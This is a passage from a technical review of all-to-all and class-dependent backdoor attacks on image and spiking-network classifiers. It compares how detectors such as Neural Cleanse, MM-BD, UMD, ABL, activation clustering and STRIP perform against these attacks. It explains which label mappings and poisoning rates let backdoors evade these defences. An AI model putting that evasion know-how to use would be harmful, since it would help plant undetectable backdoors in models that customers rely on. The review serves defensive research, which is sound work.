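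| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 points (10 targets) | 17.5 points | 5.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 points (20 targets) | 14.0 points | 6.4 points | 14.1 points |

The large gains are on the datasets with many classes. A random division of ten classes will sometimes put similar ones together, but with a hundred classes this almost never happens. When every class has its own target, no grouping is possible, and the gain is about six points on all three datasets. The cyclic rule is a weak baseline anyway, because on CIFAR-10 it sends each class to the next one in alphabetical order, regardless of how the images look.

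An ablation separated the effect of grouping from the effect of target choice by randomizing one at a time. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets and a poisoning rate of 2.5%, replacing the similarity-based groups with random ones lowered the result by 23.8 points, while keeping the groups but choosing the targets at random lowered it by only 0.8. With 100 targets, random targets caused the larger drop, 7.1 points, and random grouping lowered the result by less than one point because each group contained a single class. So the choice of target seems to matter when there are many targets, even though the correlation test on CIFAR-10 was inconclusive.

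The similarity that helps the model learn seems to depend more on the pictures than on the particular network used to measure it. Wang and colleagues repeated the five-target experiment on CIFAR-10 using distances computed with two other architectures and a different training algorithm, but kept the victim's model the same. The success rates differed by at most 3.3 points.

On Tiny-ImageNet, neither the usual mappings nor the improved ones worked at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which the average gains above exclude. The dataset has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, so the attacker had 500 poisoned pictures, or two or three per class. With 500 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the data or 50 per class, the improved mapping with five targets succeeded 87.7% of the time. A better mapping makes each example more useful to the model, but apparently can't make up for having only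 two or three per class.

### Triggers that obscure the class

The trigger can also make a class-dependent rule harder to learn. Wang and colleagues compared small patches with two triggers that cover the whole picture: a faint overlay of random pixels and a wave pattern. With five targets on CIFAR-10, the patches reached about 90% success at a rate where both whole-picture triggers stayed below 80%. (The paper gives this rate as 0.1%, but its other results, such as 73.0% at 0.2%, suggest that it means 1%.)

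Their explanation is that an overlay disturbs the features the model uses to recognise the class. This wouldn't harm an attack with a shared label, because the model doesn't need to recognise the class. A 3×3 patch covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and usually leaves the object visible.

A trigger that covers the whole picture isn't necessarily a problem, though. WaNet's warp and LIRA's noise both cover it, and their all-to-all success on CIFAR-10 was within about a percentage point of clean accuracy. Both were designed to be nearly invisible, so they probably remove little information about the class. The comparison with Wang and colleagues' attacker is inexact, because that attacker only supplies data, while the WaNet and LIRA attackers also controlled the training.

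### Spiking networks

The weakest results come from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. These networks often process data from cameras that record changes in brightness. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an all-to-all attack on 11 classes of filmed hand and arm gestures. They were mainly studying defence and knew of no all-to-all attack on such networks, so they adapted an attack that uses a fixed patch and a shared label.

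With a shared label, the patch succeeded on all triggered recordings. When the target was instead the class next to the true one, the average success rate over ten models was 63.9%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Doubling the poisoning rate reduced the success rate to 11.8%, barely above the 9% that random guessing among 11 classes would give. A more advanced attack, which generates a different trigger for each recording, had a success rate of 100% with a shared label and 0% with neighbouring classes as targets.

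Poor gesture recognition can't explain these failures, because models with the shared-label patch backdoor still classified about 98% of clean recordings correctly. The all-to-all models must have had trouble detecting the trigger, learning the mapping or combining the two. Their attack was also weaker at the higher poisoning rate, which Li and colleagues call counterintuitive and don't explain. A shortage of examples may have contributed to the failures, because the dataset has only about a hundred training recordings per gesture, but a shortage alone would have made the attack stronger at the higher rate.

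This is a side experiment on one dataset with an adapted attack, so the training settings may be partly to blame. Spiking networks can learn several targets when each has its own trigger and the model doesn't have to recognise the class. *T-Backdoor* (2026), an attack of this kind, reports an average success rate above 86% at 10% poisoning on a version of CIFAR-10 for event cameras. Doubling the poisoning rate to 20% raised success to as much as 97.5%.

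### How weak these attacks really are

The belief that attacks with varying labels seldom succeed is partly right. The clearest measure of the cost is how much poison an attacker needs for the same result. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, three attacks had almost identical success rates:

| Targets | Mapping | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | shared label | 100 | 87.8% |
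| Five | similar classes grouped, distant targets | 500 | 87.7% |
| Five | random | 2,500 | 87.6% |

The researchers didn't test every rate, so the random mapping might have reached this level with somewhat fewer than 2,500 pictures. Even so, an attacker who can contribute only a hundred pictures has a strong reason to prefer a shared label. On a dataset with hundreds of classes, a class-dependent attack with so few pictures may not work at all.

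An attacker who can poison several percent of the data loses much less. A dishonest trainer loses still less on datasets that the model classifies well, as the results for WaNet and LIRA show. The ceiling limits the attack most where the model is least accurate, and a victim may be reluctant to use a model that misclassifies four in ten pictures. People are likely to rely most on accurate models, and on those an all-to-all attack can succeed almost as often as a shared-label attack.

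An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous. A model with 91.7% accuracy gives any particular wrong label to about 0.9% of pictures on average. Wang and colleagues' weakest all-to-all attack raised this to 43.8% with a hundred poisoned pictures. At that rate, an attacker who can try three different pictures has about an 82% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Nguyen and Tran also considered their lowest all-to-all result, 78.6% on faces, harmful enough for real use.

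A partly learned backdoor does not necessarily make the model worse at its ordinary task. Wang and colleagues found that, with the improved mappings and poisoning rates of up to 1%, the model's clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of a backdoor-free model's. They also found that several defences that stop a shared-label attack often fail against class-dependent ones.

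## Detecting a backdoored model by reconstructing its trigger

A customer who buys a trained model usually can't see the training data and doesn't know what a trigger would look like. The customer can still search for one using trigger inversion, which finds the smallest change to inputs that makes the model output a given class. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse (2019), needs only the model and a few clean images of each class.

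### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse looks for a shared-label backdoor by finding, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class, then checking whether one of the patches is unusually small. Making an ordinary model classify every picture as "deer" would require covering a large part of each picture with something deer-like, but a white square of nine pixels is enough if the model has a backdoor with "deer" as its shared label.

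The search describes a patch with two arrays. The pattern u holds new pixel values, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the new value replaces the old one. A picture x then becomes

(1 − m)·x + m·u,

calculated separately for each pixel. For a class t, the search adjusts m and u to make the following sum as small as possible:

−(average of log p(t)) + λ × (sum of all values in m).

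Here p(t) is the probability that the model gives to class t for a patched picture. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in t, and the second falls as the patch shrinks. The search adjusts the weight λ according to whether the patch changes enough predictions. Xiang and colleagues, who reused this search in their detector, required the patch to change 90% of predictions. They started from a mask that covered the whole picture, ran the search five times on CIFAR-10 and kept the smallest result.

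On a model with ten classes, this gives ten patch sizes. Suppose they are 20, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 103, 105, 108 and 110 (invented numbers). Neural Cleanse tests for an outlier with the median absolute deviation:

1. The median of the ten sizes is 99.
2. The distances from 99 are 79, 9, 7, 4, 1, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 11, and their median is 6.5.
3. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 gives 9.6. The constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
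4. The smallest patch is 79 below the median, so its anomaly index is 79 / 9.6, or about 8.2.

The cut-off is 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model as backdoored and identifies the class with the patch of size 20 as the target. If that patch had a size of 88, its index would be about 1.1, and the model would pass. The test uses medians because one extreme value barely affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the patch of size 20 would be less than three standard deviations from the mean, because it lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

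A cut-off of 2 is rather low for Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues point out that it suits a test of a single value, whereas Neural Cleanse tests one per class. If the trigger sizes in a clean ten-class model were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one falling at least two standard deviations below the mean would be about 21%. In their experiments, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged four of ten clean CIFAR-10 models.

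### Why it misses class-dependent labels

Under the cyclic rule, the white square makes the model classify cats as deer and deer as dogs. When Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that makes the model classify every picture as a deer, the square works only on the cats, about one in nine of the pictures that aren't already deer. The patch must also work on classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, where the backdoor doesn't help, so it has to be about as large as in a clean model. The same is true for the other nine target classes, so the ten sizes look like the invented list with 88 in it.

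Wang and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier. With one target class, the trigger reconstructed for that class was much smaller than the other nine. With two or more, all ten triggers were similar in size, so Neural Cleanse classified the models as clean.

They also ran the complete defence, which retrains the model to ignore any trigger it finds, and measured how often the attack still succeeded. The table shows the results at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The "improved" mappings group similar classes and give them distant targets.

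| Target classes | Success after Neural Cleanse, usual mapping | Success after Neural Cleanse, improved mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.3% (29.9) | 26.5% (27.3) |
| 5 | 70.4% (16.8) | 79.4% (7.4) |
| 8 | 73.8% (6.7) | 81.0% (1.0) |
| 10 | 68.1% (10.8) | 72.5% (14.1) |

With ten targets, the defence had little effect. Even without it, the cyclic attack succeeded only 75.9% of the time at a slightly lower poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the defence reduced the attack's success from 43.8% to 40.9%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

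With two targets, however, the outcome varied widely between runs (an average of 30% with a standard deviation of 30 points). Wang and colleagues explain that some defences occasionally succeed in this case. This is plausible, because the real trigger already sends roughly half of all pictures to each target. The search only has to extend the patch to cover the other half, and the resulting patch may sometimes be small enough to stand out. To avoid Neural Cleanse reliably, an attacker would therefore need more than two targets.

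### When every class is a target

Another problem is that the outlier test itself only compares each class with the others. Suppose a better search could find a small trigger for every target class in an all-to-all attack, with sizes of 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22 and 23 (again invented). All ten are suspiciously small, but the smallest has an anomaly index of only 1.1 because there are no normal classes to compare it with.

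The *MM-BD* detector (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) doesn't reconstruct a trigger. Instead, for each class, it starts from random noise and searches for the input that gives that class the largest lead over all the others. In a model with a shared-label backdoor, the target class can reach an unusually large lead. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that this happens because the network overfits to the trigger, which looks the same in every poisoned sample. If the target class is "deer", for example, real deer vary but the trigger doesn't, so the network learns to respond to the trigger by raising the "deer" score and lowering all the others.

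They illustrate this with a model in which the score of each class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w_c · x. Assume that the model classifies every training picture with a lead of at least τ. For a clean truck x, and for the same truck with a trigger v added and the label "deer", this means

(w_truck − w_deer) · x ≥ τ and (w_deer − w_truck) · (x + v) ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w_deer − w_truck) · v ≥ 2τ, so the trigger alone puts "deer" ahead of "truck" by at least twice the guaranteed lead on a training picture.

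The detector takes the class with the largest lead, fits a distribution to the leads of the other classes, and calculates how likely such a large value would be by chance. On CIFAR-10 models in which the trigger worked on all other classes, it detected the attack and identified the right target in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the trigger. It also flagged 13% of clean models.

If every class is a target, all the leads come from the attack, so there is no normal lead to compare them with. Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that unsupervised detection, meaning detection without examples of clean or backdoored models, is ill-posed for all-to-all attacks. This claim goes beyond the failure of Neural Cleanse, because it would apply to any statistic that a detector calculates once per class and compares only with the same model's other classes.

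### Borrowing a reference from other models

A defender can avoid the problem by getting the reference from elsewhere. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 models with all-to-all attacks and ten without, and compared the leads of the 100 target classes with those of the 100 clean classes. To measure how well a single threshold could separate the two groups, they used the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of target classes detected against the share of clean classes wrongly flagged. For false-alarm rates up to 25%, the area was 0.2470. The maximum over that range is 0.25, and random guessing would give about 0.03, so the separation was almost perfect.

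However, their attacks used a different random trigger for each class pair, so the argument about weighted sums applies to each pair separately. When all ten classes share one trigger, the resulting inequalities contradict each other, for the same reason that a trigger can't carry out the cyclic rule by adding fixed amounts to the scores. The argument then gives no reason to expect unusually large leads.

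The spiking-network study by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing this, because its all-to-all attack used one fixed patch for all 11 gesture classes. Their detector also looks for the largest possible lead, but measures it in the electrical charge that builds up in the network's last layer. They compared ten attacked models with ten clean ones and found an area under the full ROC curve of 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen class from an attacked model had a larger lead than one from a clean model 84% of the time. The models had learned this backdoor poorly, so a single trigger can leave a measurable trace even when the attack is weak.

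Neither experiment shows how a defender would set the threshold. Both papers assume that the defender has no clean model for the same task, since anyone who had one could use it instead. They suggest choosing the threshold using other knowledge of the domain, but the experiments measure only how well some threshold could perform.

An earlier method, *One-Pixel Signature* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020), depends entirely on reference models. It starts with a black image and changes one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it tries every brightness value and records the highest probability that the model gives to each class. This produces one map per class, showing how strongly each pixel can influence the prediction. Computing the maps for a 28×28 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels takes about 200,000 queries and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The method then trains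 a second network to distinguish the maps of clean models from those of backdoored ones, using up to 300 reference models of each kind.

Huang and colleagues report that this detector had a success rate above 95% on all-to-all attacks in a test with 100 models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which searches for neurons that the trigger might activate, were each right about 50% of the time. This early result contradicts any general claim that all-to-all backdoors are undetectable, but not the narrower claim in *MM-BD*, because the detector learned from labeled examples. The evidence is thin because the result appears only in a short passage of an ablation study, without the name of the dataset or the success rate of the attacks.

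Their method also becomes less accurate when the reference models differ from the one under inspection. On MNIST, the detection rate for ordinary backdoors fell from about 96% to between 77% and 85% when none of the reference models shared the suspect model's architecture. Xiang and colleagues found a more extreme failure in MNTD, another detector that learns from reference models. After they trained it on shared-label attacks, it detected none of their all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. It also missed more than half of the shared-label attacks on both datasets, so the new labelling rule can't be the only reason. In principle, the reference models could include class-dependent attacks, but they could cover only a tiny share of the possible mappings, which number in the billions even for ten classes.

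### Comparing class pairs instead of classes

UMD, a detector by Xiang and colleagues, uses the suspect model's unaffected class pairs as its clean reference. It searches for a separate trigger for each ordered pair of classes, such as one that makes the model classify cats as deer, using only clean pictures of the source class. Ten classes form 90 such pairs. A shared-label attack affects nine and an all-to-all attack affects ten, so at least 80 remain clean. With K classes, an attack with one trigger can affect at most K of the K(K − 1) pairs. The ill-posedness argument therefore doesn't apply to a detector that compares pairs, though it does apply to one that compares classes.

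Searching by pair of source and target classes also solves the problem with Neural Cleanse's search. Under the cyclic rule, the white square makes the model classify cats as deer, so the search can find a small trigger for that pair. Earlier detectors also used pairs, but they assumed a single target class.

Trigger size is a less reliable sign of a backdoor when a detector checks pairs of classes. Turning every kind of picture into a dog takes a large change, but turning only cats into dogs may not. Even clean models have pairs with very small triggers, which researchers call natural or intrinsic backdoors. Xiang and colleagues tested a version of their detector that used only the trigger size for each pair. It detected every attack, but it also flagged all ten clean models, and a much stricter threshold didn't help.

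UMD therefore also checks whether the triggers work on each other's pairs. To compute its transferability statistic T(a, b) for two class pairs a and b, the detector adds the trigger it reconstructed for a to clean pictures from the source class of b and measures the share that the model assigns to the target class of b. Suppose the search for (cat, deer) has found the white square. The square also makes the model classify deer as dogs and trucks as airplanes, so T is high from (cat, deer) to both (deer, dog) and (truck, airplane). There is no reason to expect a natural trigger that makes the model classify cats as dogs to also make it classify trucks as airplanes.

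Xiang and colleagues prove that if the attack succeeds perfectly and the search finds the best possible trigger, a trigger from one backdoored pair transfers to another backdoored pair at least as well as to any clean pair. Real triggers fall short of this ideal. If the search uses too many pictures, it tends to find features typical of the target class, which also transfer between clean pairs with the same target. UMD works better with about ten pictures per class than with more.

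With 90 pairs, there are 8,010 values of T. The next step is to find a group of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group and badly to pairs outside it. UMD gives each candidate group A the score

H(A) = (lowest average transferability between a member and the other members) − (highest average transferability from the group to a pair outside it).

The first term averages T in both directions. No two pairs in a group may have the same source class, as in the definition of an attack. Suppose that the ten backdoored pairs transfer to each other at 0.85 and to clean pairs at 0.05 (invented numbers). A group of only three of them scores 0.85 − 0.85 = 0, because the seven left out respond to the trigger just as well. The full group of ten scores 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. The second term thus lets UMD work out how many pairs are in the attack without being given the number.

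Trying all possible groups would take too long, so UMD starts with two pairs that transfer well to each other and repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest score. Once it has as many pairs as there are classes, it chooses the group size with the best score. It repeats this from five starting points.

This procedure always returns a group, even for a clean model, so UMD needs a final test. It takes 1 divided by the trigger size for each pair, so that small triggers give large values, and calculates

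r = (median inside the group − median outside) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation outside).

For example, if typical trigger sizes are 20 inside the group and 100 outside, the medians are 0.05 and 0.01. With a median absolute deviation of 0.001, r is about 27. Using the group's median prevents a single natural backdoor from causing a false alarm. Computing the deviation only from pairs outside the group keeps the suspected pairs from distorting the reference.

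The threshold for r rises with the number of pairs outside the group, because an extreme value is more likely to occur among more pairs. At the 95% confidence level, the threshold is about 3.2 for ten classes with ten pairs in the group, and about 4.0 for 43 classes with 43 pairs in the group. Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2 regardless of the number of classes.

### How well UMD works

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 attacked classifiers and ten clean ones for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, which contains ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They trained most of the attacked models in sets of 20, half with a small patch of random colour and position as the trigger and half with a faint X across the picture. The all-to-all attacks used random one-to-one mappings instead of the cyclic rule. In the attacks with two, five or eight class pairs, each source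 class had its own target and the trigger wasn't meant to affect other classes. An attack with two pairs therefore has only two source classes, unlike Wang and colleagues' attack with two targets, in which all ten classes are sources.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that each detector classified correctly. K-Arm (2021) searches for triggers without being given the number of source classes in the attack. It has no built-in way to set a detection threshold, so Xiang and colleagues chose one that limited false alarms to 5%.

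| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | set in advance | 0.90 |
| Shared label | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Two pairs | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Five pairs | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Eight pairs | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| All-to-all | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average over attacks | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 20% to 30% of the models with class-dependent backdoors and 40% of the clean ones, so a flag was not useful evidence of such a backdoor. Its score of 0.55 on shared-label attacks is low for the attack it was designed to find. Half of those attacks used the faint X, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a patch. In the tests by Wang, Xiang and colleagues, it detected 97% of shared-label attacks with a patch taken from *BadNets*, but only 37% of those that changed a single pixel. Xiang and colleagues found the expected pattern more clearly on GTSRB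 and Imagenette, where Neural Cleanse scored 0.85 on shared-label attacks on both datasets and between 0.05 and 0.35 on all the others.

UMD averaged 0.91 on GTSRB and 0.85 on Imagenette. K-Arm came fairly close, with 0.87 and 0.77, even though its designers didn't intend it for several targets. Xiang and colleagues suggest that K-Arm did well because it can find a trigger that works on only one source class, and a class-dependent attack is a set of one-to-one attacks that share a trigger. K-Arm's main weakness in practice is its threshold, which a customer without reference models couldn't choose in this way.

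When UMD detected an all-to-all attack, it also identified 98% of the backdoored pairs on CIFAR-10, which helps a defender remove the backdoor. On Imagenette, it identified only 65%, probably because natural backdoors took the place of some of the real pairs.

UMD looks for a group of class pairs, but it can even find attacks that use a single pair, because the model often learns other pairs by accident. It detected eight of ten such attacks on CIFAR-10. A model trained on cats that carry the trigger and the label "deer" often labels other animals with the trigger as deer too. For some classes that the attacker hadn't poisoned, the trigger worked on more than 80% of pictures.

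The numbers come from small samples. Each score for an attack on CIFAR-10 is based on 20 models, so one model changes it by 0.05, and each score for clean models is based on only ten. The one false alarm on CIFAR-10 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of either 5% or 20%.

All 280 attacks were also strong, with success rates of at least 78%. UMD searches for a trigger that works on 90% of the pictures from the source class. Xiang and colleagues note that this percentage shouldn't be much higher than the model's clean accuracy, which is the usual ceiling for an all-to-all attack. On a model with 58% clean accuracy, like the Tiny-ImageNet ones described earlier, even the attacker's own trigger would fall short of 90% for most class pairs. It would also fall short if the model had only partly learned the backdoor, as in Wang and colleagues' cyclic attack with 100 poisoned pictures.

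Xiang and colleagues tested a milder version of this by cutting the poisoned pictures in an all-to-all attack from 3,000 to 1,500. UMD still detected all ten models, but the share of pairs it identified fell from 92% to 70%, because some pairs no longer had a high success rate. They didn't test attacks as weak as those with a few hundred poisoned pictures.

### The cost of checking every pair

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, whereas UMD runs one per ordered pair of classes. UMD therefore needs 90 searches for ten classes, 1,806 for the 43 traffic signs in GTSRB and 999,000 for 1,000 classes. On a single graphics card, UMD took about 0.3 hours for a CIFAR-10 model, 2.5 hours for GTSRB and 4.3 hours for Imagenette, whose images are much larger. At the Imagenette rate of nearly three minutes per pair, checking a model with all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet dataset would take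 more than five years on the same card.

The searches are independent, so a defender with many GPUs could run them in parallel. Xiang and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods that spend less time on unpromising pairs. Even Neural Cleanse is slow when there are many classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured about five minutes for a CIFAR-10 model and three hours for one with the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10 because they judged that the larger datasets would take too much computation. The *MM-BD* detector was the fastest of these methods, taking 27 seconds on CIFAR-10 and a little over eight minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, but its unsupervised version can't handle an all-to-all attack.

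### Natural backdoors

UMD reduces false alarms from natural backdoors but doesn't eliminate them. It flagged two of the ten clean Imagenette models. A natural trigger is most likely to cause a false alarm if the same small pattern makes the model assign several classes to one target, because a trigger estimated for one class pair then also works for the others, as in a shared-label attack. Natural triggers seem less likely to imitate an all-to-all attack, since a single pattern would have to send different classes to different targets.

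Li and colleagues (2025) still describe natural backdoors as an open problem for both spiking and ordinary networks. They give the example of a classifier for simple digits that can make a confident prediction from just a few pixels. Those pixels act like a trigger, although nobody planted them and the model is working as intended. A detector with access only to the finished model can measure the pattern's size and identify which classes it affects, but it has no record of how the model learned the pattern.

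The trigger's origin may not matter much to a customer deciding whether to use the model. If a small sticker makes a classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, anyone who discovers this can exploit it, even if nobody poisoned the data. The origin matters more when the customer wants to hold the supplier responsible, but a small reconstructed trigger isn't sufficient evidence for that.

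## Spotting poisoned samples in training and in use

A victim who trained the model can also search the training set for poisoned samples, and anyone who runs the model can screen its inputs for a trigger. Several defences test samples one at a time. Many of these look for samples on which the model is unusually confident, either because it learned the label very early or because it still predicts that label when the image is corrupted. A shared target label produces this behavior because the trigger alone determines the prediction, whereas a class-dependent label also depends on the sample's original class.

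### Samples that the model learns first

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes that a model's loss falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which uses ABL as a baseline, describes three stages. In the first, the model trains for 20 passes over the whole poisoned set with a modified loss function that pushes a sample's loss back up when it drops below a set level. This holds most clean samples near that level, while samples that the model learns very quickly still fall below it, and ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In the second stage, the model trains on the other 99% of the data. In the third, ABL "unlearns" the isolated samples by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on them, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target label.

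On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1% is 500 images. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the success rate of a shared-label BadNets attack from 100% to 3.04% without lowering clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found that the model clearly learned poisoned samples first only when there was one target label. With ten, the poisoned samples had higher loss than the clean ones. Sorting by loss would then pick out easy, correctly labeled pictures, and ABL would unlearn those.

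The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B), a later defence, relies on the same assumption. Wang and colleagues ran it with three warm-up passes, 100 passes of ordinary training and 50 of semi-supervised training, in which the model sees some samples without their labels. At a poisoning rate of 5%, V&B reduced the attack's success rate to 0.7% with one target and 4.6% with two. The rate was still 58.9% with five targets and 85.4% with ten, almost as high as the 86.7% that the ten-target attack reached without a defence.

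A model can also learn poisoned samples more slowly than clean ones. DBD, another baseline in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, first learns features from the pictures without labels, then trains only the last layer on the labels for ten passes. In this set-up, the poisoned samples are learned more slowly and have the higher loss. Features learned without labels should still place a picture of a cat with the trigger near other cats, so the label "deer" doesn't fit it. This reasoning doesn't require the wrong labels to agree, so it should also apply to cyclic labels. DBD wasn't among the six defences that Wang and colleagues tested.

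### Samples that stand apart in feature space

A network's last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, from which the model computes the class scores. Many defences assume that poisoned and clean samples lie in different regions of this feature space. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues call this assumption latent separability in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). With a shared label, the pictures labeled "deer" include real deer, which the model recognises by shape and fur, and pictures of other things, which it classifies as deer because of the white square.

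Chen, Carvalho and colleagues based a detector on this difference in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They train a model on the suspect data, collect the features of all samples with the same label, compress them to a few dimensions and divide them into two groups with the k-means algorithm, which makes each group as compact as possible. K-means returns two groups even for clean data, so the detector needs another rule to determine whether one of them is poison. In their experiments, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while the poison formed a separate, smaller group. They also suggest using the silhouette score, which should be low for a clean class.

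Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on MNIST with cyclic labels, so a triggered 5 had the label "6". Across all their experiments, k-means put the poisoned samples in a different group from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. Their explanation for the separation fits class-dependent labels: the model classifies a real 6 as a 6 because it looks like a 6, but classifies a triggered 5 as a 6 because it looks like a 5 and has the trigger. Activation clustering examines each class by itself, so unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't need an unpoisoned class for comparison.

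Cyclic labels do make the poison a smaller part of each class. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with 5% poisoning, relabeled pictures made up 31% of the deer class under a shared label and 5% of every class under cyclic labels. Let q be this share, and let D be the distance between the average features of the poisoned and the clean samples. Dividing a class of n samples into its poisoned and clean parts reduces the total squared distance that k-means minimises by

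n · q(1 − q) · D².

q(1 − q) is 0.214 for a share of 31% and 0.048 for a share of 5%, so the 5% group has to lie about 2.1 times as far from the clean samples to reduce the total by as much per sample as the 31% group does. K-means will produce a different split, such as one between close-ups and distant animals, if that reduces the total by more.

The same quantity matters for spectral signatures, a method that finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the samples farthest along it. *PiDAn* (2022) explains that this works if the averages of the two groups are far apart compared with the variation within each group. The gap between the groups adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line that joins their averages, so a small share is again harder to detect.

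However, the usual rules for how much to remove favour the defender when labels are cyclic. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) has spectral signatures remove 1.5 times the poisoning rate from every class, which is 7.5% in this example. Under cyclic labels, this removes 375 of the 5,000 pictures in a class, enough to include all 250 poisoned ones. Under a shared label, it removes 544 of the 7,250 pictures labeled "deer". Since 2,250 of those 7,250 are mislabeled, even a perfect ranking would leave three quarters of the mislabeled pictures in place. *PiDAn* used a quota of 15% and found that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poisoned samples on ImageNet and less than 30% on GTSRB.

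In the same 2023 paper, activation clustering discards any group that makes up less than 35% of its class. The 5% groups are well below that cutoff. Under a shared label, the group would probably also include the 250 triggered pictures that really show deer, which would bring it to 34.5% of the class, just below the cutoff.

Both methods can also fail against a shared label. Khaddaj and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with two triggers at poisoning rates of 1.5% and 5%, always with one target label. After each defence, they measured how often the retrained model classified triggered pictures correctly, which would be about 85% if the defence had worked. Activation clustering changed none of the four results by more than a percentage point. Spectral signatures raised one from 50% to 78% and another from 20% to 31%, but left both attacks at the higher poisoning rate below 14%. *An Overview of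 Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions a similar case on CIFAR-10, where the features of samples with a one-pixel trigger didn't separate well from those of clean samples. A failure against cyclic labels on CIFAR-10 would therefore be weak evidence that the labels were responsible. The good result for cyclic labels comes from MNIST, a much simpler dataset.

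Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They call a feature strong if adding one more training example with it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. To measure this, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data for each attack. Their detector restored accuracy on triggered pictures to between 83% and 85% in all four cases. The assumption may hold less well for class-dependent labels, because adding one more triggered cat has little effect on the model's output for triggered trucks.

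An attack that affects only one source class is a milder form of class-dependent labelling. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) discusses one such attack, TaCT. TaCT's inventors found that earlier defences relied on the trigger dominating a picture's features whatever the picture showed. TaCT changes the distribution of features in the target class but not in all classes, so a defender can look for the one class that seems to be a mixture of two groups. An all-to-all attack would turn every class into such a mixture, so a test that compares classes with each other would have the same problem as Neural Cleanse.

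Some newer detectors depend on a shared label only in their last step. PRAETORIAN, from *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), protects networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It scores nodes by how they relate to each other and how strongly they influence the rest of the graph, without using their labels. The last step uses these scores to choose which nodes to remove, and it originally assumed one target label. For attacks with several targets, the researchers handled each suspicious label separately and did not need to change the scores. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) also reports good results against several targets with a detector for image–caption data, but in the attacks it describes, each target has its own trigger.

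### Predictions that survive blending and scaling

STRIP tests an input while the model is in use, by overlaying clean pictures on it one at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, used 100 overlays per input. For each blended picture, STRIP calculates the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

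where p_c is the probability of class c. H is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it is evenly torn between two classes. A low average suggests a trigger. Under a shared label, a cat with a white square still has the square after someone blends a truck into the picture, and the model still predicts "deer". Without the square, the prediction might be "cat", "truck" or something else.

Two later methods use scaling instead. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, which washes out most of the picture but doesn't change a white trigger square, because its pixels are already at maximum brightness. IBD-PSC amplifies the parameters that set the strength of signals inside the network, in more and more layers. Both methods rely on a triggered input keeping its predicted label under more scaling than a clean one.

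Under the cyclic rule, the prediction depends on both the trigger and what the picture shows, so losing either one changes it. If someone blends a truck into a picture of a cat with the trigger, the model may still detect the square, but it could output "deer" based on the cat or "airplane" based on the truck. Predictions for such blends can then vary as much as they would for blends made with a clean cat.

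Wang and colleagues amplified the parameters in a growing number of layers and measured accuracy on poisoned samples against the attacker's labels. Accuracy remained stable with one target but fell quickly with more. They then used IBD-PSC to remove the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 5%. The attack still succeeded 5.9% of the time with two targets, 43.0% with five, 51.6% with eight and 72.5% with ten. For five and eight targets, the standard deviation between runs was about 35 points, so the defence worked in some runs and failed in others.

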